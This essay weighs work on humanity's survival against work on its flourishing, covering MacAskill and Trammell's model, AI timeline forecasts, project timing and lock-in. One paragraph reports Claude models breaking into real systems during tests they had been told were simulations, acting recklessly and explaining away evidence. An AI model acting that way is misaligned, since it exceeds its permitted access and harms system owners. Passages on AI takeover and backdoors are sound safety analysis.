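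MacAskill had another reason to expect S to be high. Most people badly want to live through the next ten years, he argued, and will almost never do something they know has a 5% or greater chance of killing them. For the risk to be high, many lab employees, politicians and advisers would therefore have to fail catastrophically at pursuing their own interests. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people often fail to pursue their own interests when doing so takes foresight. David Mathers compared the situation to a tragedy of the commons, because a lab that holds back seldom stops the others from going ahead.

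Events in September 2026 supported Shah and Mathers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger's job is to reduce the risk, so his choice to work there may be sensible. But his estimate is more than twice MacAskill's 5%, and AI companies kept building more capable models anyway.

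Other prominent people give very different estimates. The same article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10–20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It also includes Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a number is just reporting a "gut feeling".

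Surveys depend less on who is famous. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was about 5%, or 10% on one version of the question.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked AI experts in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that faster scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe that large from any cause was 15%.

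Those forecasts don't translate directly into S. A disaster that killed 10% of people would not count as failing to survive, because the rest could usually rebuild. A takeover by valueless AI that killed no one would count, but the survey question doesn't cover it. If we treat risks of 5–25% as rough values for 1 − S, then S is between 0.75 and 0.95. With F at 0.1, the loss from non-flourishing is then 27 to 171 times as large as the loss from non-survival. Under Yampolskiy's estimate, the loss from non-survival is more than 1,000 times as large as the loss from non-flourishing.

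Recent evidence about alignment is concerning but doesn't settle how likely alignment is to fail. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that they had been told were simulations. It found that the models behaved recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe, and two newer models still behaved harmfully about 30% of the time in simulated versions of the incidents, compared with about 80% for the worst earlier model. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks, so the incidents are much stronger evidence that developers can miss serious misalignment than that today's models want power.

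### How good will the future be if we survive?

MacAskill and Moorhouse put F low for two reasons. First, they think the best futures are a narrow target. The value of a civilisation may depend on many things, such as how it treats digital minds, how many people it creates, what it thinks makes a life go well and how much of space it settles. If these multiply, small shortfalls compound. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives the example of ten factors that each reach 90% of their ideal, which gives a product of only about 35%.

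Second, they doubt that people will aim at the target. People today agree on many things that are useful for almost any purpose, but they may disagree much more once technology lets them pursue what they ultimately value. AI advisers could help them reflect, but people would start from different moral views, and some would not want to act on their conclusions. Groups with different values could trade and each get much of what they wanted. But they could also threaten to create things that other groups find terrible, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a major danger.

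A later commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* was not convinced that a near-best future is hard to reach. The commenter argued that we should judge the long-run future mainly by what its inhabitants think of it once society has settled down, because they will be much smarter than we are and understand themselves better, and their ancestors will have steered towards the world they live in. The commenter granted that a stable society could still be oppressive. That is a large exception, because the people in power might be content with a society that makes most of its members miserable.

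People also disagree about F on purely ethical grounds. MacAskill says medieval peasants might have thought today's rich countries were Cockaigne, a land of plenty in medieval myth, yet these societies are far from perfect. He argues that what we now imagine as utopia could also achieve only a tiny part of what is possible. If value grows in proportion to resources, a paradise confined to Earth is worth almost nothing compared with a good civilisation spread across billions of stars.

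Someone who thinks a just, happy and lasting civilisation on Earth already contains most of what matters would reject that comparison. If they also expect survival to lead to such a civilisation, they might put F at 0.9. With S at 0.8, non-survival is then more than twice as large a loss as non-flourishing. Herd leaned towards this view of value, saying he typically valued futures with some human flourishing and little suffering "vastly higher" than futures without any sentient beings.

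MacAskill and Trammell's range of reasonable inputs runs from S = 0.65 and F = 0.5, where non-flourishing is 1.9 times as large a problem as non-survival, to S = 0.99 and F = 0.01, where it is 9,801 times as large. S is higher than F in every pair they list, so non-flourishing is the larger problem in all of them. A wider range would include the lower S of people who expect takeover and the higher F of people who would be satisfied with an ordinary utopia.

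### What the model leaves out

MacAskill and Trammell think a future saved from catastrophe would often be worse than other futures in which we survive, whereas the simple model gives them the same expected value. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 0.01 and a 38% risk. The averages are still 0.1 for F and 20% for the risk. But 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so preventing one probably saves a poor future. The expected value of a saved future is therefore 0.019 instead of 0.1, and removing all the risk would add only 0.0038 to V instead of 0.02.

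Larks, another commenter, thought the relationship could run the other way. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single all-powerful government might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. If we swap the numbers, so that the more dangerous world has F at 0.19 and the safer one has F at 0.01, the expected value of a saved future rises to about 0.18, which makes preventing a catastrophe nearly twice as valuable as the simple model suggests.

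West doubted there was much of a relationship in either direction, because his estimate of the risk depended largely on technical questions such as how hard alignment is. MacAskill replied that if your work prevented a catastrophe, alignment must have been possible, and a sensible society would probably have prevented the catastrophe without you. This argument works well for dangers that a competent government could easily remove. It is weaker if alignment is a hard research problem, since even a well-run world might need one more good researcher. Some projects also raise both S and F, which the model allows for but a comparison of the two losses obscures.

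The line between survival and flourishing causes another problem. Suppose humans stay in control in 80% of futures, which are worth 0.12 on average, and AI takes over in the other 20%, which are worth 0.01. These takeovers count as survival because 0.01 is above MacAskill and Trammell's threshold of 0.001. S is then 1, and all the lost value counts as non-flourishing. But preventing the takeovers would still add 0.022 to V, slightly more than removing all the risk in MacAskill's main example.

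A safety researcher's work does not become less useful just because the takeover it prevents would have had a little value. MacAskill and Trammell say in Forethought's supplement that they don't want to win the argument by relabelling work to prevent takeover as work on flourishing. The safest way to avoid this is to compare how much particular projects add to V, whatever they are called.

Their assumption that failure is worth zero also fits some catastrophes better than others. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, they think another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our region of space if nobody from Earth did. Both possibilities make human extinction a smaller loss. They reduce the loss from an AI takeover less, because an AI that spread through space could prevent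 new civilisations from arising and take resources that aliens would have used well. The argument therefore weakens the case for preventing pandemics more than the case for AI safety.

The model also assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than nothing, raising S would do harm, while raising F would still do good. JackM raised this possibility in the comments, citing wild animals that suffer and digital minds that people create to use. MacAskill thought wild animals would matter little and the treatment of digital minds much more, because the sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and digital minds could use far more of it than animals could. West cautioned, much as Manheim had, that it is hard to find projects that reliably improve the future, citing rights for digital minds as an example.

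The average future can be good even if some futures are terrible. Suppose three quarters of surviving futures are worth 0.2 and one quarter are worth −0.2. F is still 0.1. Raising the bad quarter to zero would increase F to 0.15 and, with S at 0.8, increase V by 0.04. That is twice the gain from removing every risk to survival. MacAskill gives suffering perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but suspects that making good futures better is usually a higher priority, partly because people have struggled to find ways to reduce the worst risks.

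JackM also objected that getting through this century is not enough if a catastrophe follows in the next. MacAskill answered that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. A 50% chance of failing after 2100, for example, halves the gain from an extra point of S and the gain from an extra point of F, so their ratio stays the same. This answer leaves out work that reduces the later risks themselves, such as helping people make wiser decisions. MacAskill thinks that work would look more like work on flourishing.

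The model counts only the long-run future, so people alive today barely appear in it. MacAskill accepts that duties to them generally favour work on survival. Someone who shares John's and Colbourn's wish not to die soon can therefore agree with every number in his example and still reasonably fund safety first.

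## How much do short timelines weaken the case for flourishing work?

MacAskill and Trammell's formula has no term for time, so a project that would raise F by one point looks equally good whether it takes six months or fifteen years. But a project that finishes after humanity has made its most important decisions may not raise F at all. Many critics of flourishing-focused work have short timelines, meaning they expect AI able to transform the world to arrive within a few years. In late 2026, several well-known forecasters moved sharply towards that view.

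### Where forecasts stood at the end of 2026

The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then hire the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

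Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. But they relied heavily on a very uncertain estimate for one company, as METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

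Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects longer timelines. In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI systems improving AI will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put that chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

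Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but he thinks the median hides the most important part of his view, which is how wide the range is. He puts 80% of his probability between three and 100 years away. He published this in March, before METR's report, so he may have changed his mind since.

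In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and he himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That is a good reason to shorten timelines, but a forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still misjudge how far it has to go. Ord made this point in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), saying that AI keeps mastering new benchmarks but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains after them or ten.

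The forecasts also change much faster than slow projects finish. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter, and the sharp revision followed in November. Someone who starts a five-year project because of this month's forecast will probably see many new forecasts before finishing it.

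### How an early deadline affects a project

A project does good from the day it is ready until the day its work stops mattering. Suppose a training programme takes three years to produce its first useful graduate. If the work stops mattering in two years, the programme achieves nothing. If it stops mattering in five years, graduates get two years of useful work, and if it stops in 15, they get 12. Going from 15 years to five cuts the time available by two thirds but the useful work by five sixths, because the start-up delay stays the same.

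How much time is left for a project depends on the kind of work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguishes several dates that people call "timelines", including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. A junior alignment researcher may have little to contribute after the first of these dates, while a diplomat negotiating a treaty could still matter until the second. Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic but unlikely that human decisions will lose their power to change the outcome during 2027, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

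Short timelines weaken the case for every slow project, including slow safety work. Ord's examples of work that pays off only after some years include founding a research field, writing a book, completing a PhD, rising through a government, and training promising students in AI safety. Some flourishing-focused work is much faster. In a comment on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill suggested easy ways to make an AI-enabled coup harder: getting agreement that AI systems should follow the law, and checking models for hidden backdoors. A company could do either within a year or two.

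A critic who uses short timelines to dismiss research on space law should be equally doubtful about a new PhD programme in alignment. But flourishing-focused projects are probably slower on average, because someone who wants to work on the political rights of AIs, for example, may first have to start an organisation.

### The student who starts in 2028

MacAskill used the same reasoning against safety groups at universities. In October 2025, he supposed that the typical member of an effective altruism student group is 20 and that almost all members need three years before they contribute meaningfully to AI safety, so they would start in 2028 at the earliest. They would get a few years of work in the futures he considered typical, but almost none if AI came sooner, which is when he thinks extra technical safety researchers are most needed. He concluded that student groups should put more weight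 on other areas, many of which remain relevant after it is too late to affect alignment. He said the argument wasn't yet a "slam-dunk" but would get stronger over the next couple of years.

The objection from short timelines has become stronger. If MacAskill's 20-year-old student joins a group in December 2026, they will be ready at the end of 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI companies will by then have stopped preferring even the best human researchers to AI. With Ord's median of 2038, the student would still have about eight years, and with Erdil's median of 2040, about ten.

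MacAskill's claim that the other areas avoid the problem is the weak step in his argument. A student who wants to work on AI rights also needs time to learn, and AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably beat them at legal theory too. If AI has taken over, nobody will need the theory. A person's position could remain useful, because a voter, official or judge may still have a say in what AI is allowed to do, even if AI does all the research. MacAskill's argument therefore works better for students going into government or public debate than for those who want to write papers.

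The three-year delay is also MacAskill's rough assumption, and he gives no data for it. If an intensive fellowship could cut the delay to one year, a student who joined in December 2026 would be ready at the end of 2027. For anyone with short timelines, shortening the training would help much more than changing its subject.

### MacAskill's replies

MacAskill expected the objection that this other work is useful only if AI takes a long time. He accepted that it is less useful if AI arrives in, say, three years, but said it is still somewhat useful. That is true of the quick projects against coups, but it is hard to reconcile with his expectation that most people will work elsewhere until the newer areas mature. If AI arrives in three years, those people will never switch, and their interest in flourishing will have achieved very little.

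He also said that futures in which AI comes later deserve a lot of weight. Even the AI Futures Project's forecast leaves a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will not arrive before 2028. But it could still arrive in 2029, and a ten-year project depends on a substantial chance that it arrives after 2036. Someone can reject a 2027 forecast without believing that chance is substantial.

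Ord argued that slow projects can be worth doing even if AI might arrive before they are finished. He told Wiblin that this risk might reduce a five-year project's expected value by between a fifth and a half, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one. With a 50% reduction, a project with ten times the impact is still five times as good in expectation. Someone who gives the project only a 5% chance of finishing in time would need it to have more than 20 times the impact of a quick one to prefer it.

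His examples show that such multipliers are possible. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, but there was time, and many people who now work on the largest risks have told him it inspired them. But these are among the most successful projects of their kind. The typical new organisation or book has a much smaller multiplier, and people can't know in advance whether their project will be one of the exceptions.

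### Should people act as if time is short?

Some people who think AI will probably take longer still prefer to plan for an early arrival. If AI comes soon, researchers will have had less time to solve alignment and governments less time to prepare, so the danger is greater. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each one contributes a larger share of the effort. If AI comes in 2045, thousands of people who are now children can help by then. Ord, who wants more long-term projects, agrees that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and addresses the period when society is least prepared.

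This changes how much weight each scenario should get. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. If an hour of work does twice as much good when AI arrives early, the early scenario gets a weight of 0.6 and the late one 0.7, so planning for late arrival is still better. If the hour does three times as much good, the early scenario's weight rises to 0.9, and planning for early arrival is better.

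MacAskill doubts that effort does the most good in scenarios where AI arrives early. He says that with more time, a movement can grow exponentially, and people will know more and make better decisions. He expects a very early arrival to be chaotic, with people "flying blind". But Ord argues that people have an advantage if AI comes early, because the world will look familiar. If it arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the leading companies and technologies will be much the same. By 2035, the leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, China may have invaded Taiwan, and mass unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. It is therefore easier to decide whom to persuade if AI arrives in 2028, even though nobody may know how it will behave.

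MacAskill's other argument is that a world that survives an early, chaotic transition will probably have a worse future than one that had longer to prepare. If F is 0.05 after an early arrival and 0.1 after a late one, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth half as much in the early case. This weakens the argument that safety work does the most good in that case. But if an early transition gives people more chances to ruin an otherwise good future, quick work on flourishing, such as making coups harder, may also do the most good there. MacAskill's argument supports slow projects only if people can't improve F in the short time available.

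Extremely short timelines weaken the case for new safety work as well as new flourishing work. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. If superintelligence does arrive that soon, neither a new alignment researcher nor a new scholar of AI rights would have time to do much, and the best options would be things people can do immediately.

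### When to do which kind of work

Ord set out the considerations more generally in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He starts with "nearsightedness", the idea that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what would help. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to AI safety and then discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

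Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from correcting its course sooner. Someone trained early has longer to use the training, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research must also happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this last effect mattered.

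Ord concluded that people should spend the decade to 2024 mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and do more of the specific research in later decades. When he was writing in 2014, the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. By his reasoning, someone who now expects transformative AI within a few years should favour specific work, because the danger is close enough to study and there is little time left for growth. That is a problem for flourishing-focused work, which is young enough that it would normally benefit most from growth. MacAskill compares the newer areas to work on AI takeover in about 2014.

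Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to put numbers on the choice. He compared a little extra safety work aimed at AI that arrives soon, which then meant within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from ten researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller field. The relative value of work on the two scenarios is:

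v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × n(soon) / n(later) × r(later) / r(soon)

Here v is the value of the extra work, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how well people today can target their work at it, and r is the total effort the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, although they thought early arrival much less likely.

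Cotton-Barratt then made the opposite assumption about growth, that work done now attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each scenario, not on future effort. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much, so the ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work aimed at later arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

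The estimates varied so much that the ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest answer for every quantity, to 153, using the highest. But today's forecasts push both models in the same direction. If someone thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and keeps the other medians, the ratios become 15 and 3, both in favour of early arrival. Those medians compared periods decades apart, so they would probably be smaller for a choice between 2028 and 2038.

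These arguments compare two kinds of safety work, and the same reasoning favours flourishing-focused work aimed at early arrival. They also depend on much more effort being available later. On Forethought's newsletter, a reader suggested that if existential risk is especially high in the coming years, people should reduce it first. MacAskill agreed, but only if the less urgent problems will get enough attention later. It seems very likely that the AI safety field will be larger in 2040 if AI hasn't arrived by then. But nobody may take up work on the governance of space, in which case having more time is no reason to leave it to others.

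Fear of looking or feeling foolish can distort the choice in either direction. Cotton-Barratt worried that people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would look silly if they spent years on it and early AI didn't come. Ord now worries that people will avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI arrived first and made the work useless. Either gamble could be sensible even if it failed.

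### An example with three arrival dates

Suppose two people start work at the end of 2026. One builds a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models. It takes a year to build, and developers can use it for three years before new kinds of model make it obsolete. The other trains lawyers to draft rules on the treatment of digital minds. The lawyers need four years to become useful and can then work for up to ten. Each project does ten units of good per year of use, and both stop doing good when transformative AI arrives.

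| AI arrives at the end of | Good done by the safety test | Good done by the lawyers | Chance if AI is probably near | Chance if dates are very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 2032 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 30% |
| 2042 | 30 | 100 | 10% | 50% |

Neither set of probabilities is a real forecast. If AI will probably arrive soon, the safety test is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 18 units in expectation, and the lawyers are worth 16. If the arrival date is very uncertain, the test is worth 26 and the lawyers 56. Most of the lawyers' value comes from the scenario in which AI arrives in 2042, so whether they rank above the test depends heavily on how likely a late arrival is.

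Giving extra weight to early arrival matters less than one might expect. If the dates are very uncertain, the test would have to do more than 16 times as much good in the 2028 scenario to be more valuable than the lawyers. If AI is probably near, the test is already slightly more valuable, but training the lawyers in three years instead of four would raise their value to 19, which is more than the test's.

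The ranking also changes if the lawyers' work stays useful after AI arrives, as MacAskill expects of many of the newer areas. Suppose it stays useful for three more years, with a 20% chance that a takeover makes those years worthless. Even if AI is probably near, the lawyers' work is worth 28 units and the test 18. But if AI could draft the rules as well as the lawyers could, those extra years would add little, and the test would still rank higher.

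Training alignment researchers instead of lawyers, with the same four-year delay and useful life, would also be worth less than the quick test if AI is probably near. The example assumes that a year of each project is equally valuable, which people with different estimates of S, F and tractability dispute. Someone who thinks a year of the lawyers' work is worth twice as much as a year of testing should prefer the lawyers under either set of chances, by 32 to 18 or by 112 to 26. If AI is certain to arrive in 2028, training the lawyers is worth nothing, however valuable their work would have been.

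## Can questions about the quality of the future wait until AI is aligned?

A project on flourishing can finish in time and still achieve little if aligned AI could have helped people do the same work better and faster. Ord's plan to reach safety first and reflect afterwards is one version of this idea. Another is the "all or nothing" view that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for now, because superintelligence will either take over or help people solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

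They think waiting is right for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today can only help patients in the few years before AI can do the search better. The same could be true of moral philosophy. People with superintelligent advisers might settle in a month what philosophers have argued over for centuries, and they might know things we can only guess at, such as which AI systems are conscious.

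Work done now could also be wrong. MacAskill expects many of the ideas he lists in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) to turn out misguided, or even to do more harm than good. If one of them gets into a treaty before anyone spots the error, waiting would have been better.

But the argument for waiting depends on nothing important happening before aligned superintelligence arrives. That period may last for years, and AI could create new problems well before it is wise enough to solve them. The argument also depends on whoever controls superintelligence wanting to use it for everyone's benefit. A dictator could instead use a perfectly aligned AI to stay in power.

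### Which questions can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare for a problem now if at least one of three things is true:

- The problem will arrive before AI that can help solve it.
- Some opportunity to influence the problem will disappear before that AI arrives.
- Work now would make AI's help arrive sooner, reach more people or give better guidance.

Opportunities can disappear because early rules set precedents. For example, the norms countries are now working out for autonomous weapons could affect how large their drone armies become. Negotiating a treaty or replacing a leader whose term has just begun also takes years, however clever the advisers are.

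Rivals also have a reason to agree to share the gains while nobody knows who will win, and the winner will no longer have that reason. The United States and China, for example, could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything, since 20% would already make them enormously rich.

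But the winner would have no reason to keep its earlier promise either, unless something forced it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible would be very hard, though they think AI could help. An agreement that nobody can enforce would do little good, even if the two countries signed it early.

Early work on getting help from AI is more straightforward. If researchers collect good examples of the reasoning a particular problem requires, developers may be able to train a useful adviser a few months earlier, possibly in time for a crisis. Governments can change the rules that stop officials in sensitive posts from using the best models. Companies can decide whether an AI adviser will question a politician's views or simply flatter them.

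By the same test, some problems can mostly wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse give nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences as examples. They expect both to come late, though they would still like a few people to become experts in them. Choosing between several very good futures can probably wait too, as long as nobody makes the choice for everyone else in the meantime.

Some questions can wait only if people act now to keep them open. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until there is broad approval. This would leave the hard question of who should own the stars to wiser people with better advice. Without an agreement, whoever launches first may decide it.

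### Control, legal status and space

The clearest example of a question that can't wait is who should control the first very capable systems. Whoever builds a superintelligence must decide whose orders it follows, and the obvious default is the board or government in charge of the project. MacAskill thinks AI labour could quickly make up more than 99% of the economy, in which case the people running that project might in effect govern the world. They could choose to hand power back, but if they had seized it, nobody else could get the superintelligence to remove them, because it would obey them.

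MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect humans to try to seize power before any AI takeover. Taking control would surely be easier for an AI system with help from willing people who already had some power.

Several groups can influence this now and may lose their influence later. AI researchers can refuse to work for reckless companies, but that gives them influence only until AI can do their jobs. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have bargaining power because they make chips or chipmaking equipment, and new factories take a long time to build. Someone who thinks all other questions about flourishing should wait can still make an exception for this one.

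The legal status of AIs is a harder case, because much of the philosophy could wait. Nobody knows which systems are conscious, how to weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies, or what counts as death for a mind that someone can restore from a saved file. AI might help with all of these questions, but companies will employ huge numbers of AI agents before anyone has answered them. Corporations already have legal rights, so MacAskill expects people to make economic arguments for giving AI agents similar ones.

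Some mistakes here would be much harder to reverse than others. Suppose a country with 10 million human voters gives the vote to 1 million AI instances, which double in number every month. After four months there are 16 million AI voters, enough to defeat any proposal to take their vote away. Treating AIs entirely as property could also last, because owners would get used to the income and MacAskill expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights. People have overturned similar arrangements, such as slavery, but only after centuries of suffering.

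Only a provisional rule on digital minds is therefore needed now; a full theory can wait. MacAskill suggests that new laws on AI rights should expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date gives little protection if the people who benefit from a rule can also decide whether to renew it.

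Claims to resources in space may be the most permanent of the three, but most of the work on them looks less urgent. MacAskill expects leaders to take large-scale settlement seriously only deep into the period of explosive AI progress, perhaps a few years before settlement happens. By then they could have very good AI advice. He also says he has no good answers to questions such as whether everyone should get an equal share of the stars.

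The case for acting now is that early rules about space may set lasting precedents. The last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by around 2027. Rules about asteroid mining might later shape claims on much larger resources. MacAskill suggests adding a clause that requires international agreement for any journey beyond the solar system, and thinks it might meet little resistance because hardly anyone cares about the subject yet.

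A country that became overwhelmingly powerful might ignore the clause. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a clear violation of international law would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. This is a reasonable argument for having a few space lawyers work on rules that keep options open, but a poor one for a large research programme on how to divide up the galaxies.

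### Do the effects of present action fade?

This early work is pointless if its effects soon fade, and Hutchinson has a strong intuition that they will. She accepts that AI could make some effects last longer, since many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died and AI might make people immortal. But new technology has tended to upset the balance of power, and AI will bring a lot of new technology very quickly. She also doubts her intuition, because the world after superintelligence may be so different that past experience is a poor guide.

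*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the main argument that AI could stop this fading. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how this could work. A dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The government gives the AGI authority over the AI systems that run the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. When newer systems take over some of the work, the government reloads the original AGI to check that their goals still match its own. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what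 the American constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this kind of lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Their argument is still a problem for anyone who wants to wait until AI is aligned. The government in MacAskill's example can't enforce its constitution unless it can reliably give an AGI the goal it wants, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Solving alignment would therefore also make this kind of lock-in possible. If a powerful government wanted to use it straight away, there might be very little time to reflect after alignment is solved.

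Other changes could have similar effects. Rulers could copy their own minds, and parents or governments could choose the values of the next generation. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new inventions will no longer threaten those in power. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot.

MacAskill also argues that temporary control could become permanent. A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether a government can achieve it depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 10% chance of failing at every stage, it has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages. If the chance of failure starts at 10% but halves at each stage, the government has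 about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. Past rulers have mostly faced a risk that did not fall in this way, and MacAskill's argument depends on AI making it fall for future rulers.

MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. In the comments on Hutchinson's post, he gave a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He gave a lower chance, without a number, that the effect would also be predictable. These are one person's guesses, and the lower chance is what matters to someone choosing a project.

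Something can also last for ever without making early work on it valuable. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, imagined that the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens proves permanent. He thinks that slightly less spending on the campaign would have left the expected number of caged hens in a million years unchanged. He would value the extra spending by multiplying the increase in the chance of a ban by how much sooner a ban gets hens out of cages, which he puts at about three to ten years. This is a good objection against working on reforms that will happen anyway. It has less force when two lasting outcomes compete, such as a world dictatorship and a world of many free countries. MacAskill therefore requires that an outcome could easily have gone the other way, and that its effects be very persistent and predictably good or bad.

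#### Is extinction a special case?

Ben Millwood questioned the other half of Hutchinson's view, that preventing extinction clearly has permanent effects. If the risk of extinction stays at 10% per century, saving humanity this century gains it about ten more centuries on average. The gain is astronomical only if the risk is high now and later falls close to zero for good. People who expect this often argue that humanity will settle space, and that no single disaster could reach every settlement. But Millwood pointed out that settling space could protect ideas and social structures in the same way. He accepted that someone could still reasonably think only survival will last, but they would need to explain why settlement protects people and not their institutions.

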